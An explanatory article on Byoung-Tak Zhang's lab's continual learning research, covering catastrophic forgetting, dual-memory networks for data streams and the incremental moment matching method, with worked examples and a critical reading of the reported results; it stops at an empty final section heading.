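# Byoung-Tak Zhang's continual learning research and incremental moment matching

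## The forgetting problem and Zhang's aim of machines that learn like children

Byoung-Tak Zhang is a computer scientist at Seoul National University (SNU) in South Korea, where he leads the Biointelligence Lab. Between 2015 and 2017, Zhang, his doctoral student Sang-Woo Lee and several colleagues worked on continual learning, also called lifelong learning, in which a neural network learns from data or tasks that arrive one after another without losing what it learned before. Their best-known result is incremental moment matching, a 2017 method that trains a network on each task in turn and then merges the resulting sets of weights into a single network. The lab also has the much broader aim of building machines that learn about the world roughly as small children do.

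### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training changes the weights in small steps that each lower the network's error on the current examples. This works well when all the examples are available from the start and repeat in mixed order, but badly when they arrive in blocks.

Suppose an engineer trains a network with one output unit per digit to read handwritten digits. The 0 to 4 images come first, until the network gets nearly all of them right, and then training continues on 5 to 9 only. Because the second phase includes no old digits, the measured error doesn't reflect any damage to the old skill. Training adjusts the weights to fit the new digits, including many weights that the network used to recognize the old ones. The effect is most direct at the output units. "3" is never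 the right answer in the second phase, so training keeps lowering its score, whatever the image. Soon the network labels a handwritten 3 as an 8 or a 5. Researchers call this sharp loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. People forget too, but someone who learns Spanish after French does not normally lose their French so quickly.

One remedy is to keep the old images and train on all ten digits together. But the storage and computation required then grow with every task, and sometimes the old data are gone or the law forbids keeping them (medical records, for instance). Much of the research on continual learning is about how closely a network can match the results of joint training without keeping all the old data.

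How bad the forgetting looks depends a good deal on the test. Suppose that after both phases an image of a 3 produces a score of 2 for "3", 1 for each of the other old digits, and 4 for "8". If the tester tells the program that the image comes from the first set, the program can ignore the outputs for 5 to 9 and pick the highest of the rest, which is correctly "3". Without that information, it has to choose among all ten outputs and wrongly picks "8", even though the weights and the image are the same.

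Part of the difference comes from the number of options, because blind guessing scores 20 per cent among five digits and 10 per cent among ten. A larger part arises because the second test requires the network to tell 3s from 8s, and neither phase of training contained both. The network learned to score the old and new digits in separate phases, and training never put those scores on a common scale. Accuracy figures from tests that supply the task identity are therefore not comparable with figures from tests that withhold it.

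### The posterior, and two ways to protect old knowledge

Probability theory has a clean answer to forgetting, at least on paper. Instead of a single setting of the weights, consider a probability distribution over all possible settings, which gives the plausibility of each one in light of the training data. This distribution is the posterior. If θ stands for the weights, D₁ for the images of 0 to 4 and D₂ for the images of 5 to 9, Bayes' rule gives

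p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | θ) · p(θ | D₁)

provided the two sets are independent once the weights are fixed. The posterior from the first set becomes the starting point, or prior, for the second. The result is the same as if the learner had seen both sets at once, and it does not require a single old image. So a learner that followed Bayes' rule exactly would have no catastrophic forgetting to overcome. The trouble is size. Nobody can compute or store the exact posterior of a network with millions of weights, so practical methods keep a crude summary of it, and forgetting returns through whatever the summary leaves out.

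Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, uses a summary of this kind. After the first task, it records the final weights and an estimate of how much the task depends on each one. During the second task, it adds a penalty for moving each weight, proportional to the weight's importance and the square of its distance from the recorded value. This keeps important weights close to their recorded values while letting unimportant ones change freely.

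Learning without forgetting (LwF), from 2016, protects the network's behaviour rather than its weights. Before training on the new task, it runs the old network on the new task's images and stores the outputs. It then trains the network both to give correct answers on the new task and to reproduce the stored outputs. In the digit example, the images of 5 to 9 stand in for the missing 0 to 4, which helps only to the extent that the old network's response to a 7 carries information about how it handles a 1.

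### Zhang and the 2013 framework

Zhang became interested in neural networks when few others were. His interest began with a paper on artificial neural networks that he came across in his third year at university, according to *한국형 제조특화 로봇이 美·中 패권 뚫을 무기...피지컬 GPT 선도해야*, an interview with him by the ZDNet Korea reporter 진 (2026). He then studied in Germany alongside Sebastian Thrun, later a founder of Google's self-driving car project. According to the SNU Biointelligence Lab's career summary, Zhang received his doctorate from Bonn in 1992, spent three years at the German National Research Center for Information Technology, and became a professor at SNU in 1997. He became director of the university's new AI institute in 2019. By June 2026, according to 진, he headed SNU's healthcare AI institute, chaired South Korea's K-Humanoid Alliance and ran Tomorrow Robotics, which he founded to build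 general-purpose AI for robots.

Lee was the first author of the lab's main papers on continual learning, but Zhang had set out what a lifelong learner should try to do before any of them. *Information-Theoretic Objective Functions for Lifelong Learning* (Zhang, 2013), a theoretical paper without experiments, starts from the observation that conventional machine learning assumes all the training data are available when learning begins. A lifelong learner gets its data in sequence and does not keep them for repeated use. Zhang asked what quantity such a learner should maximise.

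The framework describes an agent in a loop with its surroundings. At each moment t the agent has a memory state mₜ (its model of the world), senses something, sₜ, and takes an action, aₜ. Leaving the actions aside, the update is

P(mₜ | s₁…sₜ) ∝ P(sₜ | mₜ) · Σ P(mₜ | mₜ₋₁) · P(mₜ₋₁ | s₁…sₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the possible previous memory states. Read from right to left, the agent starts with its beliefs after the last observation, carries them forward one step, and reweights them by how well each memory state accounts for the new observation. The full version adds a factor for how the memory determines the action and makes what the agent senses depend on that action. This is Bayes' rule again, with the posterior of one step serving as the prior of the next.

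Suppose a robot faces a lamp and two buttons, only one of which works the lamp, and it starts by giving each button a probability of 0.5 of being the working one. The lamp lights nine times in ten when the robot presses the working button, and one time in ten when it presses the other. The robot presses the left button and the lamp lights, so the probability that the left button works rises to 0.9. When the same thing happens again, the probability rises to about 0.99. The robot can now discard both observations, because that probability contains all the information they gave about which button works.

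The robot also produced its own evidence by pressing a button instead of waiting, and Zhang classifies learners by this difference. Passive learners take the data as they come, as in forecasting a time series or tracking a target. Active learners influence what they learn from, either selectively, by picking some of the incoming examples, or creatively, by generating new ones. With the digits, a passive learner sees whatever images the engineer supplies. A selective learner could skip the 7s it already recognizes with confidence, while a creative one could draw a shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 and ask for its label. Zhang had published on both kinds of active learning since 1991, but the usual experiments on catastrophic forgetting, including those with incremental moment matching, are passive because the researcher fixes the order of the tasks and the network doesn't choose its examples.

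Different learners need different objectives. For a passive learner Zhang considers plain prediction error, and also predictive information, which measures how much the past reduces uncertainty about the future. A related option compresses the past while keeping whatever helps with prediction. For an agent that acts but receives no rewards, one candidate is empowerment, the amount of influence the agent's choice of action can have on what it senses next. Empowerment is zero if the outcome is the same whatever the agent does. For an agent with rewards, Zhang arrives at a combined objective of this form:

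predictive power + w₁ × expected reward − w₂ × information cost

Predictive power is how much information the current state and action give about the next state. It acts as a kind of curiosity because it favours actions from which the agent can learn how the world works. Information cost is how much information about its situation the agent must use to choose an action. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the trade-off. Zhang takes most of the ideas from other researchers, whom he cites, and adds the common Bayesian frame and the classification.

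Zhang writes in the paper that revising a model over a lifetime typically requires "restructuring of models rather than parameter tuning". Yet incremental moment matching, the lab's most cited method, is parameter tuning. It averages the weights of several networks, which makes sense only if the networks have the same structure. EWC is also parameter tuning, and LwF mostly is. Zhang states the claim in his introduction without testing it, and leaves how a learner should discover and revise its knowledge structures to future work, so the claim is better read as a research direction than as a finding. The lab's later work did keep the Bayesian half of the framework.

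### BabyMind and the toddler experiments

Zhang's research on child-like learning became an organised project, Baby Mind, some years later. In October 2020 ETNews, a South Korean technology newspaper that spells his name Jang Byeong-tak, reported that it was one of two main projects at the AI institute, alongside the Video Turing Test, which aimed at AI that could follow the story of a television drama. Baby Mind was Zhang's own project, modelled on how children learn from birth to 24 months by exploring the world with their eyes, ears, mouth, hands and feet.

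Zhang based his case for starting with babies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard can be easy for machines, and vice versa. AI could beat the best players of chess and go, but giving a machine the perception and motor skill of a one-year-old remained extremely difficult. According to ETNews, Zhang's explanation was that sensing and movement had evolved over millions of years. He planned to use robots because he thought a machine that can see and hear will learn faster if it can also feel the objects it picks up. He also thought engineering alone would not be enough and wanted to involve medicine, biology, psychology and even music.

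The project's own description is more specific about learning. SNU Biointelligence Lab's *BabyMind* contrasts infants, who learn from sparse and noisy experience without explicit teaching, with machine learning systems that need huge labelled datasets. It lists several themes:

- curiosity-driven learning from scarce data, in which the learner seeks out what to learn next;
- two memories, a fast one for episodes and a slow one for general knowledge (an idea from complementary learning systems theory in neuroscience, which the lab's dual-memory networks had already used);
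- developmental stages that lead from sensing and movement to reasoning with symbols;
- concepts grounded in sight, sound and language together.

The project's output was more miscellaneous than these aims. The page lists 26 selected publications from 2019 and 2020, including work on singing-voice synthesis, audio watermarking and a visual illusion. Only one, a 2020 paper by Taehyeong Kim, Zhang and others, mentions continuous learning in its title. It is about learning from a stream of data in which only some examples have labels. The project also produced a virtual environment for training agents and a collection of recorded Korean child language, which both seem closer to the stated purpose.

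Later experiments from the lab started from the idea that toddlers explore freely before they pursue definite goals. *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which Zhang co-authored, tested this with agents that learned by trial and error. At first the agents received a reward only for reaching the goal (a sparse reward), and after a switch they also received a bonus for getting closer (a dense reward). The team tried three switch times within the first quarter of training. On a simulated robot arm, agents that switched at the latest of the three scored 94, against 64 with dense rewards throughout and 0 with sparse rewards throughout. The two earlier switches scored only about 65, so nearly all the advantage depended on the timing. *From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added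 mazes modelled on Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that had first explored without rewards did better than the others once rewards appeared. In a cluttered playroom maze, the best switch time scored 25.8, against 18.9 for dense rewards only and 17.5 for sparse rewards only. All three switch times beat both alternatives in this maze. The researchers still had to choose the moment of the switch by hand.

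These experiments bear on BabyMind's themes of curiosity and developmental stages. They don't measure forgetting, and they have little bearing on whether a network keeps an old skill while learning a new one. The agents pursue the same kind of goal throughout, while the reward changes.

The nearest thing to a statement from Zhang connecting the two lines of work is on the website of the SNU Biointelligence Lab. There the lab asks how the brain learns so "rapidly, flexibly, and continuously" in a changing environment, and gives as its ultimate goal a model of the brain that develops into human-level intelligence through lifelong interaction with its surroundings. In an undated interview from the ChatGPT era, Seoul National University's *Humans and AI Will Live and Evolve Together*, Zhang argues that an AI needs a body and has to learn by itself through sensors, because a system trained only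 on text cannot properly understand the difference between a cup and a bucket. Speaking to 진 in 2026, he similarly complained that today's AI learns from text and a few pictures and ignores the other senses, though by then he had factory robots in mind.

Zhang does not seem to have said explicitly, in English or in Korean, that solving catastrophic forgetting is a step towards machines that learn like children. The link is an inference from shared themes: data that arrive in sequence, a fast memory beside a slow one, and learning that never stops. The inference is reasonable, but the dates limit it. Incremental moment matching appeared in 2017 and the AI institute that housed BabyMind opened in 2019, so the method cannot have come out of the project. The case for a link is stronger for the dual-memory networks, which used paired memories before BabyMind did and which the lab tried on video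 of people's everyday lives.

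## Dual-memory networks for data streams, 2015 to 2017

The dual memory architecture combines a set of deep neural networks, which are slow to train, with a small shallow network that can update after every example. The lab published it as a workshop paper in 2015, a conference paper in 2016 and a journal article in 2017. It began as a way to keep image recognition up to date. In the later papers, the lab linked it to a theory of human memory and applied it to video of people's daily lives.

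### Complementary learning systems theory

The theory starts from a conflict between two functions of memory. To learn what dogs are generally like, a person should adjust their ideas only slightly with each new dog, so that one three-legged dog doesn't distort their general idea of dogs. To remember where they parked this morning, they have to store a single event at once. A network that changes fast enough to store a single event would change too much with each new example to learn the general pattern.

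James McClelland and two colleagues proposed the theory in 1995. In their account, the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual episodes, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, slowly builds up general knowledge. The hippocampus also replays its episodes to the neocortex, which can then absorb them gradually, mixed with older ones.

In his doctoral thesis, *깊은 신경망 기반 일상 행동에 대한 평생 학습* (이, 2018; English title *Lifelong Learning of Everyday Human Behaviors using Deep Neural Networks*), Sang-Woo Lee named this theory as the motivation for the architecture. The deep networks (the "deep memory") correspond to the neocortex and gradually acquire structured knowledge. The shallow network (the "fast memory") corresponds to the hippocampus and learns the specifics of individual experiences. The match is loose, because in the theory the fast system trains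 the slow one, whereas in the lab's 2015 design the deep networks learn from a store of examples and then supply features to the fast memory.

### A growing ensemble of deep networks

Lee, Heo and colleagues presented the first version in *Dual Memory Architectures for Fast Deep Learning of Stream Data* (2015). They argued that internet companies would want to update their services with the data that users upload every day, using little computation. Two of the five authors worked at Naver Labs, part of the South Korean internet company Naver, which supported the research.

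They allowed the system to keep a limited number of recent examples, 10,000 in their illustration. New examples push out old ones, and the deep memory trains on the stored examples. The simplest way to use such a store is to train one network on examples 1 to 10,000, a fresh one on examples 10,001 to 20,000 and so on, and to combine their answers. The finished networks no longer change, so they cannot forget. But each has seen only a small part of the data, which is too little for a deep network to develop good features.

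The remedy was weight transfer, in which the system copies the previous network's weights, apart from the output layer, and trains the copy on the new examples instead of starting from random weights. The new network therefore starts with features that earlier networks learned from data no longer in the store. Lee and colleagues also tried a more elaborate scheme, in which one general network provided the starting weights for each new member of the ensemble. The general network trained continuously on a sliding window of examples that moved forward 500 at a time.

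They first tested the deep memory on data whose mix of classes stayed the same. They randomly divided each of three image collections into ten portions: MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small photographs, and 500,000 images from ImageNet. Even a single network that carried its weights from portion to portion did better than the ensemble of fresh networks, and the ensembles with transfer did better still. The abstract describes the architecture's accuracy as similar to that of a network trained on all the data at once. That is too generous for these tests, and they later concede that the results "may seem insufficient" by that standard. The gap narrowed when they divided CIFAR-10 into two portions instead of ten.

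### The fast memory

The fast memory takes features from the upper layers of all the deep networks in the ensemble. The 2015 version, a "multiplicative hypernetwork", multiplies these features in pairs. If one feature responds to wings and another to open sky, their product is large only when both are present, which is decent evidence for an aeroplane. Each product has a weight for each class, and the hypernetwork predicts the class with the highest weighted sum. A thousand features would give almost 500,000 pairs, so the system tries random pairs and discards those that seem least relevant.

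The idea came from Zhang (2008), *Hypernetworks*, which had proposed a model of learning and memory based on such combinations. Its memory elements are hyperedges, which can link any number of items, whereas an ordinary connection links two. In Zhang's description, the system compares each new example with the stored hyperedges, then selects and amplifies those that match. He had DNA molecules in mind as the hardware, because they can find their matches in parallel. The 2015 network kept the combinations but learned by linear regression on an ordinary computer.

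"Hypernetwork" now usually means a network that generates the weights of another network, which the lab's hypernetwork does not do. Ha (2017) used the word this way in *HyperNetworks*, and von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019), in *Continual learning with hypernetworks*, applied such a network to the forgetting problem. Their network produces a different set of weights for each task when given the task's identity.

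For each class, the fast memory learns its weights with a method called recursive least squares:

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ · [I − φₜφₜᵀPₜ₋₁ / (1 + φₜᵀPₜ₋₁φₜ)]

Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + φₜyₜ

wₜ = PₜBₜ

Here φₜ is the list of products for example t, and yₜ is 1 if the example belongs to the class and 0 if not. The vector wₜ holds the weights, and Bₜ is a running total of the products from examples that belong to the class. The matrix Pₜ shrinks as more examples arrive, so later examples change the weights less than early ones. At the start, P₀ is the identity matrix I and B₀ is zero.

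With a single weight, P₀ = 1. Suppose two examples arrive, both with φ = 1 and y = 1:

- After the first, P₁ = 1 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/2 and B₁ = 1, so the weight is 1/2.
- After the second, P₂ = 1/2 × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3 and B₂ = 2, so the weight is 2/3.

Training on both examples together means choosing the w that minimises (1 − w)² + (1 − w)² + w², which also gives 2/3. The last term comes from setting P₀ to 1 and pulls the weight towards zero. Without it, the answer would be 1. The system can discard each example after using it without losing information, as in exact Bayesian updating. If the noise in the labels is Gaussian with variance 1, w is the posterior mean and P is the posterior variance.

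The guarantee holds only while the features stay fixed, and every new deep network adds features. Suppose a new network adds a second feature after the two examples. Joint training would give the two features weights of 2/5 each if the new feature were 1 on both old images, but 2/3 and 0 if it were 0 on both. P and B contain no information about which case is true, so the only way to find out is to run the new network on the old images.

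Lee and colleagues reused old images in their experiments. The fast memory learned from one example at a time, but when the ensemble gained a new network, they let the fast memory use any data it had seen. They called this a limitation and left it for later work. It is a large one for a system meant to work with limited storage, and it affects their main test of forgetting.

For that test, Lee and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images into ten portions whose classes shifted over time. The first contained only classes 1 to 3, the third classes 1 to 5, the fourth classes 2 to 6, and so on. A single network adapted quickly to each portion and forgot the earlier ones. Its accuracy stayed below 50 per cent, which was almost inevitable because no portion contained more than half of the ten classes. The ensemble passed 60 per cent but remained well below a network trained on all the images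 at once. Adding the fast memory improved on the deep memory alone, though Lee and colleagues plotted this result without giving numbers. Training the fast memory was about 100 times faster than training a new deep network.

The fast memory had access to old images that the deep networks had lost, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the design. A support vector machine, a standard shallow classifier, also did better than a single deep network when it used the same kind of features, so at least part of the benefit did not depend on the hypernetwork.

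### StarLab and the Lifelog dataset

From 2010 to 2015, the lab ran a project that used smartphone sensors to infer where the phones' owners were and what they were doing (SNU Biointelligence Lab, *mLife*). Its successor, StarLab, began in March 2015 with government funding (SNU Biointelligence Lab, *Historical Research Participation*). It replaced the phones with Google Glass, which has a built-in camera, and a smartwatch that measured movement, heart rate and the skin's electrical activity. SNU Biointelligence Lab's *StarLab* lists the dual-memory networks alongside systems for indexing past experiences, storing the day's events as "stories" and predicting what the user would do next. More ambitiously, the lab writes of "cloning" the embodied mind with wearable sensors and using the data to work out how the brain might be organised.

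This project produced the second version of the architecture. In *Dual-Memory Deep Learning Architectures for Lifelong Learning of Everyday Human Behaviors* (2016), Lee, Lee and colleagues kept the division between a slow memory for lasting patterns and a fast one for changing local behaviour. They also kept weight transfer and added an online learning algorithm for "incremental features", which appear during learning. The 2015 version had to return to old data when such features appeared. By the time of Lee's thesis, the fast memory was a "multiplicative-Gaussian" hypernetwork.

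They tested it on the Lifelog dataset, first-person video collected over 46 days from three people wearing Google Glass. Each frame has labels for location, sub-location and activity, and new classes appear over time. The lab's next major paper, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Incremental Moment Matching* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017), describes the protocol best. For each person, the first 10 days were for training and the next 4 for testing. The system could update its existing networks daily and add a new one on days 3, 7 and 10, trained on the preceding 3, 4 and 3 days respectively.

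Three people recording for 14 days each would give 42 days, not 46, so either someone recorded for longer or 46 is a count of something else. The dataset contains 660,000 seconds (about 183 hours) of video, or roughly four hours a day.

Lee, Kim and colleagues also reprinted the 2016 accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Location | Sub-location | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual memory architecture | 78.11 | 72.36 | 52.92 |
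| Ensemble with weight transfer | 74.95 | 68.53 | 49.66 |
| Ensemble of fresh networks | 74.48 | 67.18 | 47.92 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 74.58 | 69.30 | 52.22 |
| Online fine-tuning | 68.27 | 64.13 | 50.00 |

Online fine-tuning, which keeps training one whole network as data arrive, does worst on the two location measures. The dual memory architecture beats it by almost 10 points on location but by less than 3 on activity. Last-layer fine-tuning, a much simpler method that trains only the output layer, closes about two thirds of that gap on the location measures and three quarters on activity. This suggests that much of the problem with online fine-tuning is that it damages features that were already good. The fast memory also seems to help, since the full architecture scores between 3 and 4 points higher than the ensemble with weight transfer on all three measures. Weight transfer itself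 has a smaller effect, at most 1.74 points.

The benefit also varied by participant. The architecture beat online fine-tuning by 14 points for one and by only about 2 for another. With three participants and no margins of error, the smaller differences in the table don't mean much.

The test days came after the training days, so the scores measure how well the system labels the next few days of someone's life. Old knowledge helps when the person returns to a place from the first week, but the test does not check what the system retains about places they never revisited. The scores are therefore weaker evidence about forgetting than the lab implies on its StarLab page, which claims lifelong learning "without catastrophic forgetting" on this dataset. The page also gives an accuracy of about 82 per cent, but this is for predicting the user's future behaviour and is not comparable with the figures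 in the table, which are for labelling the current camera view.

### The cost of keeping every network

Storing examples is awkward because someone has to decide how many to keep and which ones. Other designs with two memories avoid this. *Deep Generative Dual Memory Network for Continual Learning* (2017) replaces the stored examples with a generative model, which produces imitations of the examples it has received most often. Moon and Cho (2025), in *Expandable and Differentiable Dual Memories with Orthogonal Regularization for Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, keep no examples. One of their memories learns features that all tasks can share, and the other combines those features.

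The ensemble was a harder problem because the system has to store every network and run all of them whenever it classifies an image, so memory and computing time grow with the amount of data. At the Lifelog rate of three new networks in ten days, a single user would need about 110 after a year. In 2015 Lee and colleagues found that keeping only three of ten networks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but this was on data whose mix of classes did not change. When the classes shift, a discarded network may be the only one that learned some of them. In 2017 Lee and colleagues again pointed to the growing resources needed to run an ensemble, and this time they merged the networks into one.

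## How incremental moment matching works and what its first tests showed

Incremental moment matching (IMM) ends with a single network, so classifying an image takes no more computation after ten tasks than after one. For two tasks, the procedure that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2017 has three steps:

1. Train a network on task 1.
2. Copy its weights and train the copy on task 2.
3. Merge the old and new networks, weight by weight, into one.

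Unlike EWC and LwF, the basic form of IMM does not restrain a network while it learns a new task. The copy trained on task 2 forgets task 1 much as an ordinary network would, and merging has to restore the old skill. For a third task, the next copy starts from the task 2 network as it was before merging. Lee and colleagues tried starting from the merged network instead and got worse results on one of their digit tests.

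### The two merging rules

The "moments" in the name are the mean and variance of a probability distribution. IMM approximates each task's posterior with a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the weights that training produced. It then mixes the two Gaussians, giving the new task a share of α (the mixing ratio) and the old task a share of 1 − α. Finally, it replaces the mixture with one Gaussian, q, whose centre gives the weights of the merged network.

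Mean-IMM chooses the q that minimises

(1 − α) · KL(q₁ ‖ q) + α · KL(q₂ ‖ q)

where q₁ and q₂ are the Gaussians for the old and new tasks. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q approximates another distribution and is zero when the two are identical. For a single weight, if qₖ has mean μₖ and variance σₖ², and q has mean μ and variance σ²,

KL(qₖ ‖ q) = log(σ/σₖ) + [σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] / (2σ²) − 1/2

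Only the squared distance involves μ. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

μ = (1 − α)μ₁ + αμ₂

This is a plain weighted average. The variances of the two tasks have dropped out, so mean-IMM needs nothing except the trained weights. (Lee and colleagues print the divergence with its arguments in the opposite order, but their solution is the one for the order used here.)

A plain average ignores the possibility that one task depends heavily on a weight while the other hardly uses it. Mode-IMM takes this into account:

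μ = [(1 − α)F₁μ₁ + αF₂μ₂] / [(1 − α)F₁ + αF₂]

F₁ and F₂ are the weight's Fisher information for the old and new tasks. To calculate each, a program runs the trained network on that task's images and draws a label for each image from the network's predicted probabilities. It then finds the slope of the label's log probability with respect to the weight, squares it and averages the squares over the images. A high value means a small change in the weight would alter the predictions a lot.

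EWC uses the same quantity. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC in the preprint *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They point out that near a minimum this quantity equals the curvature of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), but can be computed from first derivatives alone. Both methods keep one value per weight and ignore how weights interact. A full matrix of interactions would have more than a trillion entries even for the digit network in the IMM experiments.

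Suppose a weight is 1 in the old network and 3 in the new one, with Fisher values of 9 and 1, and α = 0.5. Mean-IMM sets the merged weight to 2.0. Mode-IMM sets it to (4.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) / (4.5 + 0.5) = 1.2, much closer to the value the old task depends on. If each task's loss rises by ½F times the squared distance from that task's best weight, the two losses together rise by 5.0 with mean-IMM and by 1.8 with mode-IMM, which is the lowest total possible.

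Mode-IMM is named after the mode, or peak, of the mixture because Lee and colleagues wanted the most probable weights. But their derivation replaces the logarithm of a sum with a sum of logarithms, so the result can miss the peak. In the example, the mixture is highest at about 1.01, while mode-IMM gives 1.2, the peak of the product of the two Gaussians. Bayes' rule calls for this product when the two datasets are independent and the prior is flat, so mode-IMM is easier to justify than its name suggests.

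It still depends on the accuracy of the Fisher values. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested theirs by adding noise to the weights of a network that played the video game Breakout. Noise that mostly avoided the weights with high Fisher values harmed the network's play less than noise applied equally to all weights. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher values, did just as much harm as the noise that mostly avoided those weights. They concluded that the Fisher values understate how much some weights matter.

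How much IMM must store depends on whether the balance between old tasks may need to change later. If their relative shares stay fixed, mean-IMM needs only a running average and the latest unmerged network, and mode-IMM also needs a running total of the Fisher values. Giving task 1 more influence after task 5 requires the separate weights for every task, plus each task's Fisher values for mode-IMM. *A continual learning survey* (2019) describes IMM as having to store a model for each task, which is true of this more flexible version. That version's storage grows with each task, as it did in the lab's earlier ensembles, but it still runs only one network.

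### Why networks need a common starting point

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, a small network that outputs max(0, ax) + max(0, bx) computes the absolute value of x when a = 1 and b = −1. It computes the same function when a = −1 and b = 1, because this only swaps the two hidden units. Averaging the two sets of weights gives a = b = 0, so the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

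The units in a large network can be reordered in very many ways, so two networks with different random starting weights will almost never have their units in matching order. Along the straight line between the two networks' weights, the loss typically rises and then falls. Researchers measure this rise by the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two endpoints. Reordering one network's units to match the other's can remove the barrier. Making the networks wide enough can also remove it, according to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025).

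Lee and colleagues avoided the problem with weight transfer, which the lab had already used in its ensembles. They relied on an earlier finding by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that the loss usually has no ridge along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its final ones. Weight transfer starts training on the next task from the solution to task 1. That makes a smooth path plausible, but the finding covers only the loss on the task in training, so it does not guarantee that task 1's loss stays low along the same line.

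To check, they divided 18,000 CIFAR-10 photographs at random into three sets of 6,000 and trained on each set in turn. The loss between the three networks was shaped almost like a bowl, and their average did better than any of them. Without weight transfer from the first set to the second, the loss formed a ridge between those two networks. But the three sets were random samples of the same collection, so they amounted to a single task, which is an easier case than two tasks that conflict.

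All the reported IMM results use weight transfer. The paper's appendix gives the reason: "Without weight-transfer, our IMM model does not work at all." A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which published the paper, wanted such a basic limitation stated in the main text.

Two optional techniques are meant to smooth the path further. One, L2-transfer, penalises the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones during training on the new task. Other researchers had used a strong penalty of this kind to hold the weights in place and prevent forgetting. Lee and colleagues used a weak one to smooth the path and relied on the merge to preserve old knowledge.

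They devised drop-transfer, a variant of dropout. Dropout is a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training by setting their weights to zero. Drop-transfer instead sets those weights to their old values and adjusts the remaining weights so that the average is unchanged. Suppose a weight was 1 after the old task, is now 3, and has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped. The network uses 1 half the time and 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 the other half, so the average is 3. Training therefore has to find weights that work at several points along the line through the old and new values.

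The evidence for this idea came from tests of ordinary dropout on handwritten digits. Lee and colleagues randomly switched off units in a trained network to produce altered versions, then averaged pairs of them. The averages were 97.4 per cent accurate if the original network had trained with dropout and 75.7 per cent if it had not.

### Disjoint MNIST

In the disjoint MNIST experiment, the network learns the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. It has one output layer for all ten digits and no information about which group an image belongs to.

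Lee and colleagues report both untuned and tuned results. The untuned results use the most natural setting for each method, such as equal shares in the merge or a penalty strength of 1 for EWC. For the tuned results, they chose the setting by hand to find the best each method could do. They argued that this was common practice because it is hard to define a validation set when the old data are supposed to be unavailable. Tuned scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a user without the old data could expect.

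The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over ten runs. "Both" means L2-transfer and drop-transfer together.

| Method | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 47.72 | 71.32 |
| EWC | 47.84 | 52.72 |
| L2-transfer without merging | – | 85.81 |
| Mean-IMM | 90.45 | 91.92 |
| Mode-IMM | 91.49 | 92.02 |
| Mean-IMM with both | 66.10 | 93.97 |
| Mode-IMM with both | 93.97 | 94.12 |

The digits 5 to 9 make up 48.61 per cent of the test images, so plain training, which scored 47.72, got nearly all the new digits right and almost none of the old ones. EWC scored hardly any better. IMM roughly doubled the score without tuning.

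The lead looks smaller in the tuned column. Plain training reached 71.32 per cent when Lee and colleagues stopped it after a twentieth of one pass through the new digits. L2-transfer without any merging reached 85.81 per cent, about 6 points below mean-IMM. Its penalty is much simpler than EWC's, yet it beat EWC by 33 points, so EWC was an unusually weak baseline on this test.

Lee and colleagues traced EWC's failure to the biases of the output layer, the constants that raise or lower each digit's score regardless of the image. Training on 5 to 9 pushes the biases for 0 to 4 far down. These biases are the most important parameters to protect in this experiment, but their Fisher values are likely to be tiny. For an output bias, the Fisher information is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to that digit, and a confident network has p close to 0 or 1 for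 nearly every image. EWC's best penalty strength was 600 million, which also suggests that the Fisher values were tiny.

They also blamed the use of a single Fisher value per weight, which ignores interactions between weights. This can't explain the difference between EWC and IMM, because mode-IMM makes the same simplification, and mean-IMM scores within about a point of mode-IMM without using Fisher values at all. IMM more likely succeeds because it averages the networks. The old network has learned to score 5 to 9 low and the new one to score 0 to 4 low, so merging them in roughly equal parts gives neither group a large advantage.

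Without tuning, adding both optional techniques raised mode-IMM from 91.49 to 93.97 per cent but cut mean-IMM from 90.45 to 66.10. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the techniques letting the first task influence the new network too strongly. An equal average then contains too little of what the new network has learned. Mean-IMM recovered to 93.97 when they raised the new network's share to 0.75, whereas mode-IMM did best with a share of 0.45. Mode-IMM's main advantage here is that it already works well with equal shares, which matters when there is no old data to tune on.

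### Shuffled MNIST

The shuffled MNIST experiment has three tasks. The first uses the original digits, and each of the other two rearranges the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. All three tasks use the same ten labels, so every output stays in use. Forgetting is therefore much milder, and plain training still averaged 89.15 per cent accuracy.

Mode-IMM scored 98.02 per cent with equal shares, and the best variant, tuned mode-IMM with L2-transfer, scored 98.30. Mean-IMM scored 93.23 untuned and 95.02 tuned, so using the Fisher values helped on this test. Lee and colleagues' explanation of why EWC works here also fits mode-IMM. Many pixels, such as those near the edges, are blank in every original image, and the weights attached to them have Fisher values of zero. If a later task's images have ink in those places, it can use those weights without harming performance on the first task.

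Lee and colleagues did not run EWC themselves but took its figure of about 98.2 per cent from a curve plotted by Kirkpatrick and colleagues. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used dropout, stopped training early by checking the error on all the tasks so far, and chosen the best of 50 random combinations of settings. With such different conditions, a gap of 0.1 points cannot show which method is better. The result on this test is fairly read as a tie, although Lee and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance in their abstract.

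This is also the only experiment in the team's released code, *IMM tensorflow*. The code does not include the disjoint test, where IMM had its largest lead.

### From ImageNet to birds

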